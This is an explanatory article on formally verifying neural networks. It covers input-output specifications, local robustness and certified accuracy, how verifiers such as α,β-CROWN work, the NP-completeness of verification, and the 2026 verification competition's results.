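# Provable input-output properties of neural networks and what they leave unproved about harm

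## What it means to specify and verify a neural network

Neural network verification is a field of computer science in which researchers prove mathematical statements about what a trained network computes. It grew out of formal verification, the practice of proving that a program or circuit meets a written requirement. A typical statement covers a whole set of inputs. For example, researchers might prove that no small change to a certain photograph alters the label the network assigns to it, or that a controller's output stays within a limit across a range of speeds. How much such a proof contributes to safety depends on how much the proved formula differs from the safety claim people care about. This difference is the *relevance gap*, and it varies a great deal from one property to the next.

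### A network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers (a vector), such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers to produce another list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number. Verification research most often deals with the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights. Once it stops, the network is a fixed function f, and we can prove things about it as we can about any other function.

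*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its three hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output adds the first two and subtracts the third. The last two units together restore x₂, so the output is always the larger of the two inputs. A second network in the same lecture notes has the same shape but less tidy weights, such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It returns 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. These results suggest that it approximately computes the maximum. But its output is at least 0.07 for every input, because every weight leading into the output is positive, no ReLU unit can go below zero, and the final constant is 0.07. The network therefore cannot return the maximum when both inputs are negative. For −5 and −5, it returns 0.07 instead of −5.

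A classifier is a network that gives each class a number, or score, and chooses the class with the highest score. Many classifiers end with a function called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one without changing their order. "The network chooses class c" is therefore shorthand for a set of inequalities in which the score of c exceeds the score of every other class.

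A language model is also a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and its output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary to come next. A separate sampling program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again, repeating this to produce the text that users see. A claim about the finished text is therefore a claim about many runs of the network and many random draws. The inputs are discrete, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

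### Writing a specification

A specification is a formula that fixes which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, write the usual form as

for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

The specification's precondition describes the input set X, and its postcondition, ψ, describes the allowed outputs. A counterexample is an input in X whose output violates ψ, and a single one makes the specification false.

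Take an invented controller for a car's brakes. It has two inputs, the distance d to an obstacle in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. Its output b is a percentage of full braking. Two ReLU units do the work:

h₁ = max(0, 3v − d)

h₂ = max(0, v − 20)

b = h₁ − 8h₂

The engineers want the car to brake noticeably whenever something is close. Their precondition is that d lies between 0 and 10 and v between 10 and 25, and their postcondition is b ≥ 20. A proof needs two cases. Up to 20 m/s, the second unit is zero and b equals 3v − d, which is smallest at v = 10 and d = 10, where it is 20. Above 20 m/s, b equals 160 − 5v − d, which is smallest at v = 25 and d = 10, where it is 25. The two cases cover every input that meets the precondition, so the specification holds.

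If the engineers raise the top speed in the precondition from 25 to 27, the input v = 27, d = 10 becomes a counterexample, because the controller's output there is 71 − 56 = 15. The failing inputs make up about 1.5 per cent of the permitted rectangle, so fifty tests at uniformly random points would all pass nearly half the time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that a test checks one input, whereas a proof covers the entire admissible set. Testing works on networks of any size and on the real car, but passing tests prove nothing about untested inputs.

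### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a program that automatically tries to prove the specification or find a counterexample. In the field's annual competition for verifiers, each task consists of a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). A verifier can report that the property holds, that a counterexample violates it, or that the verifier could not decide.

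A verifier is *sound* if every property it proves is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is given. The braking controller shows how a verifier can be sound without being complete. A fast method tracks the range of each number in the network separately. For speeds from 10 to 25, it puts h₁ between 20 and 75 and h₂ between 0 and 5, so b is at least 20 − 40 = −20. That bound is correct but too low to prove the property. The lowest h₁ and the highest h₂ never occur together, but the method doesn't track how they vary together, so it returns "unknown" for a true property. Splitting the speed range at 20, 22.5 and 23.75 and repeating the calculation gives lower bounds of 20, 30, 27.5 and 21.25 on the four pieces, which proves the property. Complete verifiers automate this kind of splitting.

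Soundness matters more than completeness. The 2026 competition awarded 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong one. Completeness alone is easy to achieve, at least under the definition in Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), *No Soundness in the Real World*, which requires only that a verifier confirm every true property. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" whenever it finds none meets that definition, but its "true" gives no more assurance than a run of passed tests.

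A successful proof yields a *certificate*, which is a proved bound or guarantee for one network, on stated inputs and under stated assumptions. It no longer applies once the network is retrained. The assumption that is easiest to overlook is that the network computes with exact real numbers. Verifiers generally assume this, but the deployed network rounds. Szász and colleagues give the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which in standard double precision, rounding downwards, equals 0 when computed in that order and 1 if the two large terms cancel first. They built networks that detect such differences in the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to this attack. The attack requires designing the network, so it is weak evidence about networks trained in good faith, but it shows that a proof about the ideal network need not hold for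 the running program.

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that software commonly rescales inputs before passing them to the network, and that the network file doesn't record this step. A precondition written in metres may then be applied to numbers that are no longer in metres.

### Bounded specifications

In the braking example, the inputs form a rectangle, and anyone who has the output can check whether it is at least 20. More generally, a *bounded input-output specification* has an explicitly described, limited set of inputs and an output condition that can be computed from the network's output. Alberti and colleagues describe the form that the competition's original specification language was built for: each input lies between two given numbers, each output must lie between two given numbers, and one chosen output must be the lowest. Ladner and colleagues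 report that the 2026 version also handles nonlinear operations and several networks in one formula, though it is still a language for describing relations between numbers.

Many things people want from a network have no bounded specification. "The network recognises dogs" is one example, because nobody can write down which arrays of pixels show a dog. Bollig remarks that if we could, we probably would not need the network. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, makes the same observation about English-to-Hindi translation and concludes that verification has to aim at selected desirable properties instead of full correctness.

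Five families of such properties recur in the research:

- Robustness properties require the network's decision to stay the same for every input within a set distance of a given one.
- Sensitivity properties cap how much the output can change per unit of change in the input.
- Range properties keep an output within fixed limits over a region of inputs, as in the braking example.
- Monotonicity properties require a score to rise, or at least not to fall, when a chosen input rises.
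- Action rules forbid an agent to take listed actions in listed situations.

*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, a standard survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues that came out of discussions in early 2018, collects the properties that earlier work had stated or assumed. These include robustness, monotonicity, general precondition-postcondition pairs, and semantic invariance (a car detector should give the same answer when the car is elsewhere in the picture). The survey also covers several notions of fairness, assumptions about the distribution of inputs, coverage targets for testing, rules about behaviour over time, and requirements on the training algorithm.

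The survey also sorts properties by how many runs of the network are needed to show a violation. One run can show a violation of robustness around a fixed photograph. Monotonicity needs two runs. If a loan model is supposed to favour higher incomes, showing that it doesn't requires comparing its outputs for two applicants. A property that compares outputs on two or more inputs is called a *relational property*.

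Alberti and colleagues judged in 2025 that research on neural network verification was still centred on local robustness, in large part because this property is easy to specify. For images and text, they explained, it is often impractical or impossible to formulate what the network should do, whereas local robustness is well defined for any task.

### The relevance gap

In the survey, Seshia and colleagues also make an early argument that robustness results are not enough by themselves, because some misclassifications matter much more than others and the effect on the larger system is often unclear. Their example is an automatic emergency brake whose camera feeds a neural network. The requirement for the whole car is easy to formalise: whenever the car is moving, its distance to every object exceeds some safe minimum. That formula does not mention the network. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016),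 in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, had already recommended specifying the whole system rather than the learned component, because a formal definition of "recognises pedestrians" may be unattainable.

An error that violates a neural network's specification may not violate the safety requirement of the system that contains it. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) describes a simulated emergency braking system that uses an image classifier and must keep the car at least 2 metres from any obstacle. Varying the position of another vehicle and the brightness of the image revealed two kinds of error. In one misclassified image, the other vehicle was too far away to be a hazard. In another, it was driving slightly on the wrong side of the road, close enough that the error could break the 2-metre rule. A robustness specification treats both as violations.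 Deriving a specification for the network from the rule for the car is hard. Seshia and colleagues concede that the constraints they could derive can guide a search for counterexamples but do not amount to a specification of the network.

Three questions make the gap easier to measure, and they apply to any property, however exact its proof.

A proof may not cover all the inputs that matter. The braking certificate covers speeds only up to 25 m/s. At 30 m/s, with the obstacle 10 metres away, the same controller orders no braking (80 − 80 = 0), and the certificate is still true. For images, Dreossi and colleagues count 256 to the power of 1,800,000 possible colour pictures at 1000 by 600 pixels, and a proof about the neighbourhood of some test photographs covers very few of them.

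The output condition may not capture what people mean by harm. The engineers proved "at least 20 per cent braking", but they care about not hitting anything. Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second, and a stationary obstacle stands 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. Full braking would stop the car in 6.25 metres. At that speed and below, this controller never orders more than 30 per cent braking, which needs over 20 metres, so the car hits the obstacle even though the specification holds throughout. Physics at least offers a better formula for this case. For a language model, the harm may lie in what a passage means to a particular reader, which is much harder to compute from token probabilities.

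The effect of a network's output depends on conditions outside the network. The controller outputs a number, but whether the car stops also depends on ice, worn brake pads, and whether the distance sensor reported 40 metres when the true distance was 10. Outside conditions can also make a wrong output harmless, as with the misclassified vehicle that was too far away to hit.

A verifier can help with the first of these questions, since widening the precondition produces either a stronger proof or a counterexample. It cannot help with the other two, because its only inputs are the network and the formula. After reviewing the properties that researchers wrote for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance network, Albarghouthi agrees with the common view among verification researchers that specification is harder than verification.

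## Local robustness: no small change alters the decision

Local robustness spares researchers most of the work of writing a specification. They became interested in it because of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a network misclassifies them. Attack programs are good at finding such inputs, but only a proof can rule them out.

### The definition

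Let f be a classifier and let f_j(x) be the score it gives to class j on input x. Take a reference input x₀, the class c that the network chooses there, and a radius ε. The network is *locally robust* at x₀ if

for every x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε and every class j ≠ c, f_c(x) − f_j(x) > 0.

The precondition is a ball, the set of inputs within distance ε of x₀. The postcondition is the inequality f_c > f_j for each rival class j. The difference f_c − f_j is the *margin* over class j, and a verifier has to show that the smallest margin anywhere in the ball is positive.

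The double bars stand for a distance, and three distances are common:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single number in the input.
- ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of the changes.
- ℓ0 is how many numbers changed, by whatever amount.

Different distance measures can rank the same two changes in opposite order. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1. Shifting all 784 pixels by 0.1 is a change of 0.1 in ℓ∞, 2.8 in ℓ2 and 784 in ℓ0. Turning 20 black pixels white is a change of 1 in ℓ∞, about 4.5 in ℓ2 and 20 in ℓ0.

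An invented classifier with two pixels and two classes shows how robustness depends on the choice of distance. Its margin for class A over class B is 3x₁ − 4x₂ + 1. At x₁ = x₂ = 0.5 the margin is 0.5, so the classifier chooses A. The worst change in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε lowers x₁ by ε and raises x₂ by ε. This reduces the margin by 7ε, so the classifier is robust for any radius below 0.5/7, or about 0.071. In ℓ2 the worst change reduces the margin by 5ε (5 is the square root of 3² + 4²), so the limit is 0.1. In ℓ0 changing one pixel is enough to alter the decision, because setting x₂ to 1 lowers the margin to −1.5. This short calculation doesn't work for a network with hidden layers, because the worst direction changes as ReLU units switch on and off.

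Most work on certified image classifiers uses the ℓ∞ norm, with radii given as multiples of 1/255. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a radius of 2/255 allows every colour value in the image to move up or down by up to two steps.

### Sameness instead of correctness

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* why the property took this form. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input crafted so that the network's label differs from the true one. Checking for such examples requires the true label of every possible image, which nobody can supply. Researchers therefore adopted a narrower definition. They start from an image whose label they know, limit the size of the change, and assume that no change within the limit alters the true label.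 If this assumption holds, any change within the limit that alters the network's label causes an error, and researchers can detect it without defining what makes an image a 3.

A network can satisfy the formula and still give wrong answers. A network that outputs "cat" for every image is locally robust at every image and every radius. A network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed-limit sign by a wide margin may well be robust at that image too, and a proof of robustness would then show that small changes to the image don't correct the mistake.

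Researchers deal with this by measuring *certified accuracy*, the share of test images for which the network's output matches the human label and a verifier proves local robustness at a stated radius. The network that always outputs "cat" would have a certified accuracy of 10 per cent on a test set with ten equally common classes. Certified accuracy can only be measured on labelled images. When a deployed network receives a new, unlabelled photograph, a verifier may still be able to prove that no small change to it alters the decision, but that proof is not evidence that the decision was right.

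### Certified accuracy in 2026

For the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues list six image classifiers trained with recent methods for obtaining certificates. CIFAR-10 consists of small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes. The verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and ℓ∞ radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
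|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 7-layer | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider 7-layer | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 7-layer | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wider 7-layer | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 7-layer | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wider 7-layer | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is lower partly because the verifier runs out of time on some images. For the wider network at 2/255, these undecided images could account for up to 14 of the 25 percentage points lost. At 8/255 they account for at most 1.3 of about 22 points, so most of the images lost there do have a misclassified neighbour within the radius.

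Standard accuracy suffers too, because of how these networks learn. Ordinary training lowers a *loss*, a number that grows as the network's answers on the training images get worse. *Certified training* instead lowers an estimate of the worst loss anywhere in the ball around each training image. The exact worst case is too expensive to compute, so the method behind all six networks, MTL-IBP, mixes two estimates:

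α · L_ver + (1 − α) · L_adv.

L_adv is the loss at the worst input that an attack finds, so it is never above the true worst-case loss. L_ver is computed by tracking the range of each number in the network, as in the braking example, and is never below the true worst-case loss. The weight α sets the balance between high standard accuracy and strong certificates.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, measured how much standard accuracy is lost through certified training by comparing networks of the same seven-layer design. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a network trained only against attacks classified 88.23 per cent of test images correctly, and 73.26 per cent under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. Yet a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could certify only 1.2 per cent of the first 500. A network with certified training scored 81.55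 per cent on unaltered images and 70.71 per cent under attack, and the verifier certified 64.4 per cent of the same 500. At 8/255 the loss was much larger, with standard accuracy falling from 78.16 to 55.13 per cent while certified accuracy rose from zero to 35.8 per cent. On ImageNet shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, at a radius of 1/255, De Palma's best method averaged 28.62 per cent standard and 14.12 per cent certified accuracy.

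A certified accuracy of 1.2 per cent does not show that the attack-trained network is fragile. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, the true share of images classified correctly and robustly is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack. That share is between roughly 1 and 73 per cent for the attack-trained network, and between roughly 64 and 71 per cent for the certified one. The certified network may therefore be no more robust than the attack-trained one, and certified training mainly gave its users much better knowledge of how robust it is.

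Published figures also tend to be too high. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that researchers in this area commonly tune their training settings on the same test images they use to report results. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, every method's trade-off between standard and certified accuracy got worse. They also retuned four training methods from different years and found that at radius 8/255 even the oldest was among the best for some trade-offs. They conclude that results at larger radii have improved only marginally since this style of training began.

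### How little the balls cover

Even perfect certified accuracy would apply only to the neighbourhoods of the chosen images. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) found that such neighbourhoods, drawn around MNIST training images, contained none of the test images, which stand in for images the network is given later.

In one of their examples, the training image closest to a handwritten 1 in the test set is 0.5294 away in ℓ∞, but the network classifies an altered version of that training image, only 0.2 away from it, as an 8. Any ball that a verifier can certify around the training image must have a radius below 0.2, so it cannot reach the test image. More generally, in every digit class, even the two most similar images were much further apart than 0.05, the largest radius in the 2021 competition.

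Local robustness checks need not rely on training images, since a verifier can draw a fresh ball around each new image as it arrives. That is a fair response to concerns about tampering, but Geng and colleagues wanted a description of the task, which a collection of balls does not provide. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also criticizes treating data as the specification, and adds that the region belonging to a class can be too irregular to write out by hand in practice.

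Geng and colleagues instead describe the region by which units are active inside the network. For any input, each ReLU unit is either active (its value is positive) or inactive. A *neuron activation pattern* lists some units that must be active and some that must be inactive, and leaves the rest free. In a six-unit example, all ten training points of one class activated units 1, 4 and 6 and left units 3 and 5 inactive, while unit 2 varied. The pattern for that class therefore fixes those five units and leaves unit 2 free. On real data, the researchers relaxed this requirement slightly and included a unit if it was active for at least 99 per cent of the class's training images, or inactive for at least 99 per cent of them. The new specification requires class i to have the highest score for every input that matches the pattern of class i.

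For the digit 1, a verifier proved this over the whole space of possible images. The pattern matches 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 per cent. When Geng and colleagues raised the threshold from 99 to 100 per cent, admitting only units that behaved identically on every training image, the pattern had fewer conditions and matched 1,124 test images, but it was too loose to guarantee the digit. The verifier found matching inputs that the network assigned to four other digits, even within 0.2 of a single training image. The researchers also proved that no input can match the 99 per cent patterns of two different digits.

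This is a gain in coverage, but the digit 1 is a favourable case because its images resemble one another far more than those of other digits do. Results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The researchers took seven images that were not robust at the competition's radius, combined a ball ten times as large with a looser pattern, and proved robustness for three of them. Each proof rules out only one of the nine wrong classes.

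Geng and colleagues suggest that the proved pattern serves, to some extent, as a machine-checkable definition of the digit 1. That seems generous, because the proof links the network's internal activations to the label the same network outputs, and meaningless images can also match a pattern. The evidence that matching images are 1s comes from counting test images, as ordinary accuracy does.

### When the label ought to change

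Local robustness assumes that every input in the ball should have the same label, which is false for a large enough ball. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST image of a 3 that becomes a 5 when 20 pixels change. A network that is robust to 20-pixel changes has to label both images a 3. Tramèr and colleagues call such failures *invariance-based* adversarial examples, because the network's label wrongly stays the same when the true label changes.

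To find such images automatically, the researchers searched the training set for the image of a different digit that was most similar to a given test image, allowing small rotations and shifts. They then moved the test image towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, at least 70 per cent of the raters agreed on a new label for 37 of the 100 automatic examples and for 88 per cent of the handmade ones.

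The researchers tested these images on a network with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at the same radius. It kept the original test label on 96 of the 100 automatic examples, roughly as its certificate would suggest. But it agreed with the human raters on only 63 per cent of those examples and 12 per cent of the handmade ones. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct, but the formula required the wrong answer on those images.

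The networks built for robustness did worse here than one with no defences. On the automatically generated examples at radius 0.4 that had changed how people labelled the image, the undefended network agreed with the raters 51 per cent of the time, compared with 8 to 27 per cent for five hardened networks. The researchers explain that networks this insensitive can still score well on ordinary test images because tidy data sets contain cues that are both predictive and very hard to disturb. The number of bright pixels probably has little to do with whether a figure is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well, and a change of 0.4 per pixel does not remove the cue.

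Choosing a better radius doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the nearest image with a different true label is at distance ε*. A ball with a radius larger than ε* contains an image that should get a different label. A smaller ball avoids this, but the certificate then doesn't cover some images further away that should keep the original label, such as a shifted copy of the same digit. Only a distance measure that puts every image of the same class closer than any image of another class would avoid both errors. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could label a new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Local robustness was attractive because nobody had to define the correct answer, but choosing the right distance measure requires doing so.

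How much this matters depends on the radius. A change of 0.4 is 40 per cent of the brightness range, whereas the CIFAR-10 certificates in the table stop at 8/255, about 3 per cent. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. At today's certified radii, it is therefore probably safe to assume that the correct label stays the same for most clear photographs. That assumption would be less safe at much larger radii, and Kaulen and colleagues want the field to move towards certifying those.

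### When a counterexample is not a mistake

Some images are ambiguous before anyone alters them, so even a small ball around one can contain a counterexample that a person would excuse. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sloppy 0 that also looks like a 6. After a slight change, the network calls it a 6. The verifier correctly reports a violation, but a domain expert might accept either label. Afzal and colleagues call such a report a *false positive*.

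To estimate how common false positives are, the researchers had thousands of images judged by a panel of other neural networks (nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10) in place of an expert. A label counted as acceptable if about 30 per cent of the panel assigned it. By this standard, 190 of 3,320 counterexamples on MNIST were false positives (5.7 per cent), as were 75 of 2,231 on CIFAR-10 (3.4 per cent). The researchers then checked the panel's judgements by eye for one network on each data set and found that the panel had missed more false positives than it had found. The corrected counts were 79 of 695 on MNIST, or 11.4 per cent (the paper states 12.86), and 35 of 615 on CIFAR-10, or 5.7 per cent.

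Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser specification, which allows any label the panel considers acceptable for the original image. On the MNIST network they had checked by eye, false positives fell to 22 of 682 counterexamples.

They conclude that standard local robustness can be too conservative and may lead to the rejection of networks that experts would trust. Their counts support this only modestly. The verifier proved 294 of the 993 images robust under the standard property and 307 under the forgiving one. For many of the ambiguous images, when the verifier could no longer report the excusable label, it found another nearby input with a label that nobody would excuse. The forgiving property also depends on the panel's judgement, so a network can be proved to satisfy it and still make errors that the panel wrongly excused.

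## How a verifier proves a property, and how far this scales

Most leading verifiers combine three methods: interval bounds, linear bounds, and branch and bound. A network small enough to work through by hand shows what each method adds. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

The largest possible value of y is 2. The network returns it whenever x₁ = 1, because h₁ is then 1 + x₂, h₂ is 1 − x₂, and x₂ cancels. Suppose the specification requires y ≤ 2.5. This bound holds, but a verifier has to prove it without being given the maximum.

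### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation tracks the range of each number separately, as in the braking example. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight. Here x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, and so does x₁ − x₂. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 2, and therefore y ≤ 4.

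This bound is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5. For y to equal 4, x₂ would have to be 1 in the first unit and −1 in the second.

The looseness grows with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this in a verifier split across two graphics processors (GPUs), which used interval bounds for some inner units to limit communication between the GPUs. On a handwriting network with two layers of 256 units, the final bounds stayed the same to within rounding. They changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and by up to 792 with six. All of these bounds were still valid, but a bound that is off by hundreds is too loose to prove anything useful about a classifier's scores.

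### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN bounds each output by linear functions of the original inputs, so it can use the fact that two units share an input. ReLU itself isn't linear, but if its input z is known to lie between a negative number l and a positive number u, the straight line

u(z − l)/(u − l)

is never below it. Here l = −2 and u = 2, which gives the line 0.5z + 1. It meets ReLU at both ends of the range and is furthest above it at z = 0, where the line is at 1 and ReLU is at 0. Using the line in place of both units gives

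y ≤ 0.5(x₁ + x₂) + 1 + 0.5(x₁ − x₂) + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The x₂ terms cancel, which interval bounds could not achieve. The result would prove y ≤ 3.5 but not y ≤ 2.5.

For a lower bound, CROWN can use any line λz with λ between 0 and 1, since all of these lie on or below ReLU. Setting λ to 1 for both units gives y ≥ 2x₁, so the lower bound is −2. With λ at 0 for both, the bound is 0, which is the true minimum. A refinement called α-CROWN gives each unit its own slope and adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent. The upper bound stays at 3 because the range of z determines the upper line.

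Interval bounds, CROWN and α-CROWN are sound but incomplete. When their bounds are too loose, the verifier must return "unknown" or split the problem into smaller ones.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound does the dividing. The verifier picks a ReLU unit, considers separately the inputs that make it active and those that make it inactive, and computes new bounds for each part. In the worked network it can begin with the sign of x₁ + x₂:

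- If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and y equals h₂, which is at most 2.
- If x₁ + x₂ is zero or more, h₁ equals x₁ + x₂. The linear bound for h₂ gives y ≤ 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1, which can still be 3, so the verifier also splits on the sign of x₁ − x₂.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is zero or more, y equals 2x₁, which is at most 2.
  - If x₁ − x₂ is negative, y equals x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2.

Two splits therefore leave three cases, which cover every permitted input. In each of them y is at most 2, so the specification holds.

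This method is complete for ReLU networks, provided the arithmetic is exact. Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is linear on that part of the input set, and linear programming, a technique for optimising under linear constraints, can determine whether the property holds there. The method is difficult to scale because a network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ such parts, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

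Verifiers usually need far fewer. In the example, the negative case needed no second split. Units that never change state don't need splitting either. If x₁ lay between 0.5 and 1 and x₂ between −0.5 and 0.5, both sums would always be at least zero, so y would equal 2x₁ throughout and the linear bound would be exact without any splitting. This is one reason small robustness radii are easier to certify than large ones.

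A verifier can also split the range of an input, as with speed in the braking example. This works best with few inputs. In the worked network, cutting the range of x₂ into slices of width w and using interval bounds gives y ≤ 2 + w. With four slices of width 0.5, the verifier proves y ≤ 2.5, but it can't prove y ≤ 2 this way with any number of slices, even though that bound is true. Splitting on the units proved y ≤ 2 in three cases.

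The verifier α,β-CROWN combines all of these methods. When it splits a unit, it adds the split condition to the linear bound with an adjustable multiplier, β, which avoids solving a separate linear program for each part. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that this lets a GPU process thousands of parts at once. *CLIP-and-Verify* describes a recent addition that uses linear constraints to cut away regions of the input space where the property is already proved. Its developers report in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, that the addition can reduce both problem size and running time by more than half in proofs that a neural controller is stable.

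### Why the problem is hard in general

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) argued that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short justification that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would show that every problem in NP has one (P = NP).

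The proof translates a logic problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three parts, and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, use this example:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Let the inputs a, b, c and d lie between 0 and 1, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The penalty for the first clause is ReLU(1 − a − b − c), which is 1 if all three variables are false and 0 if at least one is true. To negate a, the network uses 1 − a, and it negates the other variables the same way. After simplifying, the penalties for the other two clauses are ReLU(a + c − b − 1) and ReLU(b − c − d).

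The inputs can also be fractions, and setting all of them to ½ would avoid every penalty without being a real assignment. Katz and colleagues tried to exclude fractions with an extra component, but Sälzer and Lange point out that it accepts every value between 0 and 1. They replace it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is simply the distance from x to ½. Among the permitted values, this distance reaches its maximum of ½ only at 0 and 1. The complete network adds up the four distances and subtracts the three penalties:

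y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| + |d − ½| − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + c − b − 1) − ReLU(b − c − d).

The network's output can be 2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. Setting B and C to true and the others to false gives 2, setting everything to false gives 1, and setting every input to ½ gives 0. The specification "y < 2 for all inputs between 0 and 1" is therefore false exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A verifier that could always decide such specifications quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly.

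Sälzer and Lange also repair the other half of the proof, that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed the counterexample itself as the short justification, without showing that it could always be written with reasonably few digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which units are active. Given the list, linear programming can check in polynomial time whether a matching counterexample exists. The hard part is finding the right list, which branch and bound also searches for.

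The problem remains NP-complete even for simple networks. The example has a single hidden layer of 11 ReLU units and one output, and Sälzer and Lange prove that the problem remains hard for networks whose only weights are zero, one positive value and one negative value. But NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and a trained classifier may look nothing like a network built to encode a formula. Katz and colleagues expected their verifier to perform poorly in the worst case but found that in practice it could ignore many of the ReLU units.

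NP-completeness also does not prove that a complete verifier needs exponential time, although people often infer this. It does not rule out running times that grow faster than any polynomial but more slowly than an exponential. Branch and bound takes exponential time in the worst case, but another complete method might do better.

### Results of the 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition, compared with seven ranked verifiers the year before. The organisers ran them on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 24 benchmarks (sets of related tasks), with 467 networks and 3,373 tasks in all. The organisers scaled scores so that the best verifier on each benchmark received 100, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

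Ladner and colleagues report these results for the main track:

| Place | Verifier | Score | Reported true | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
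| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
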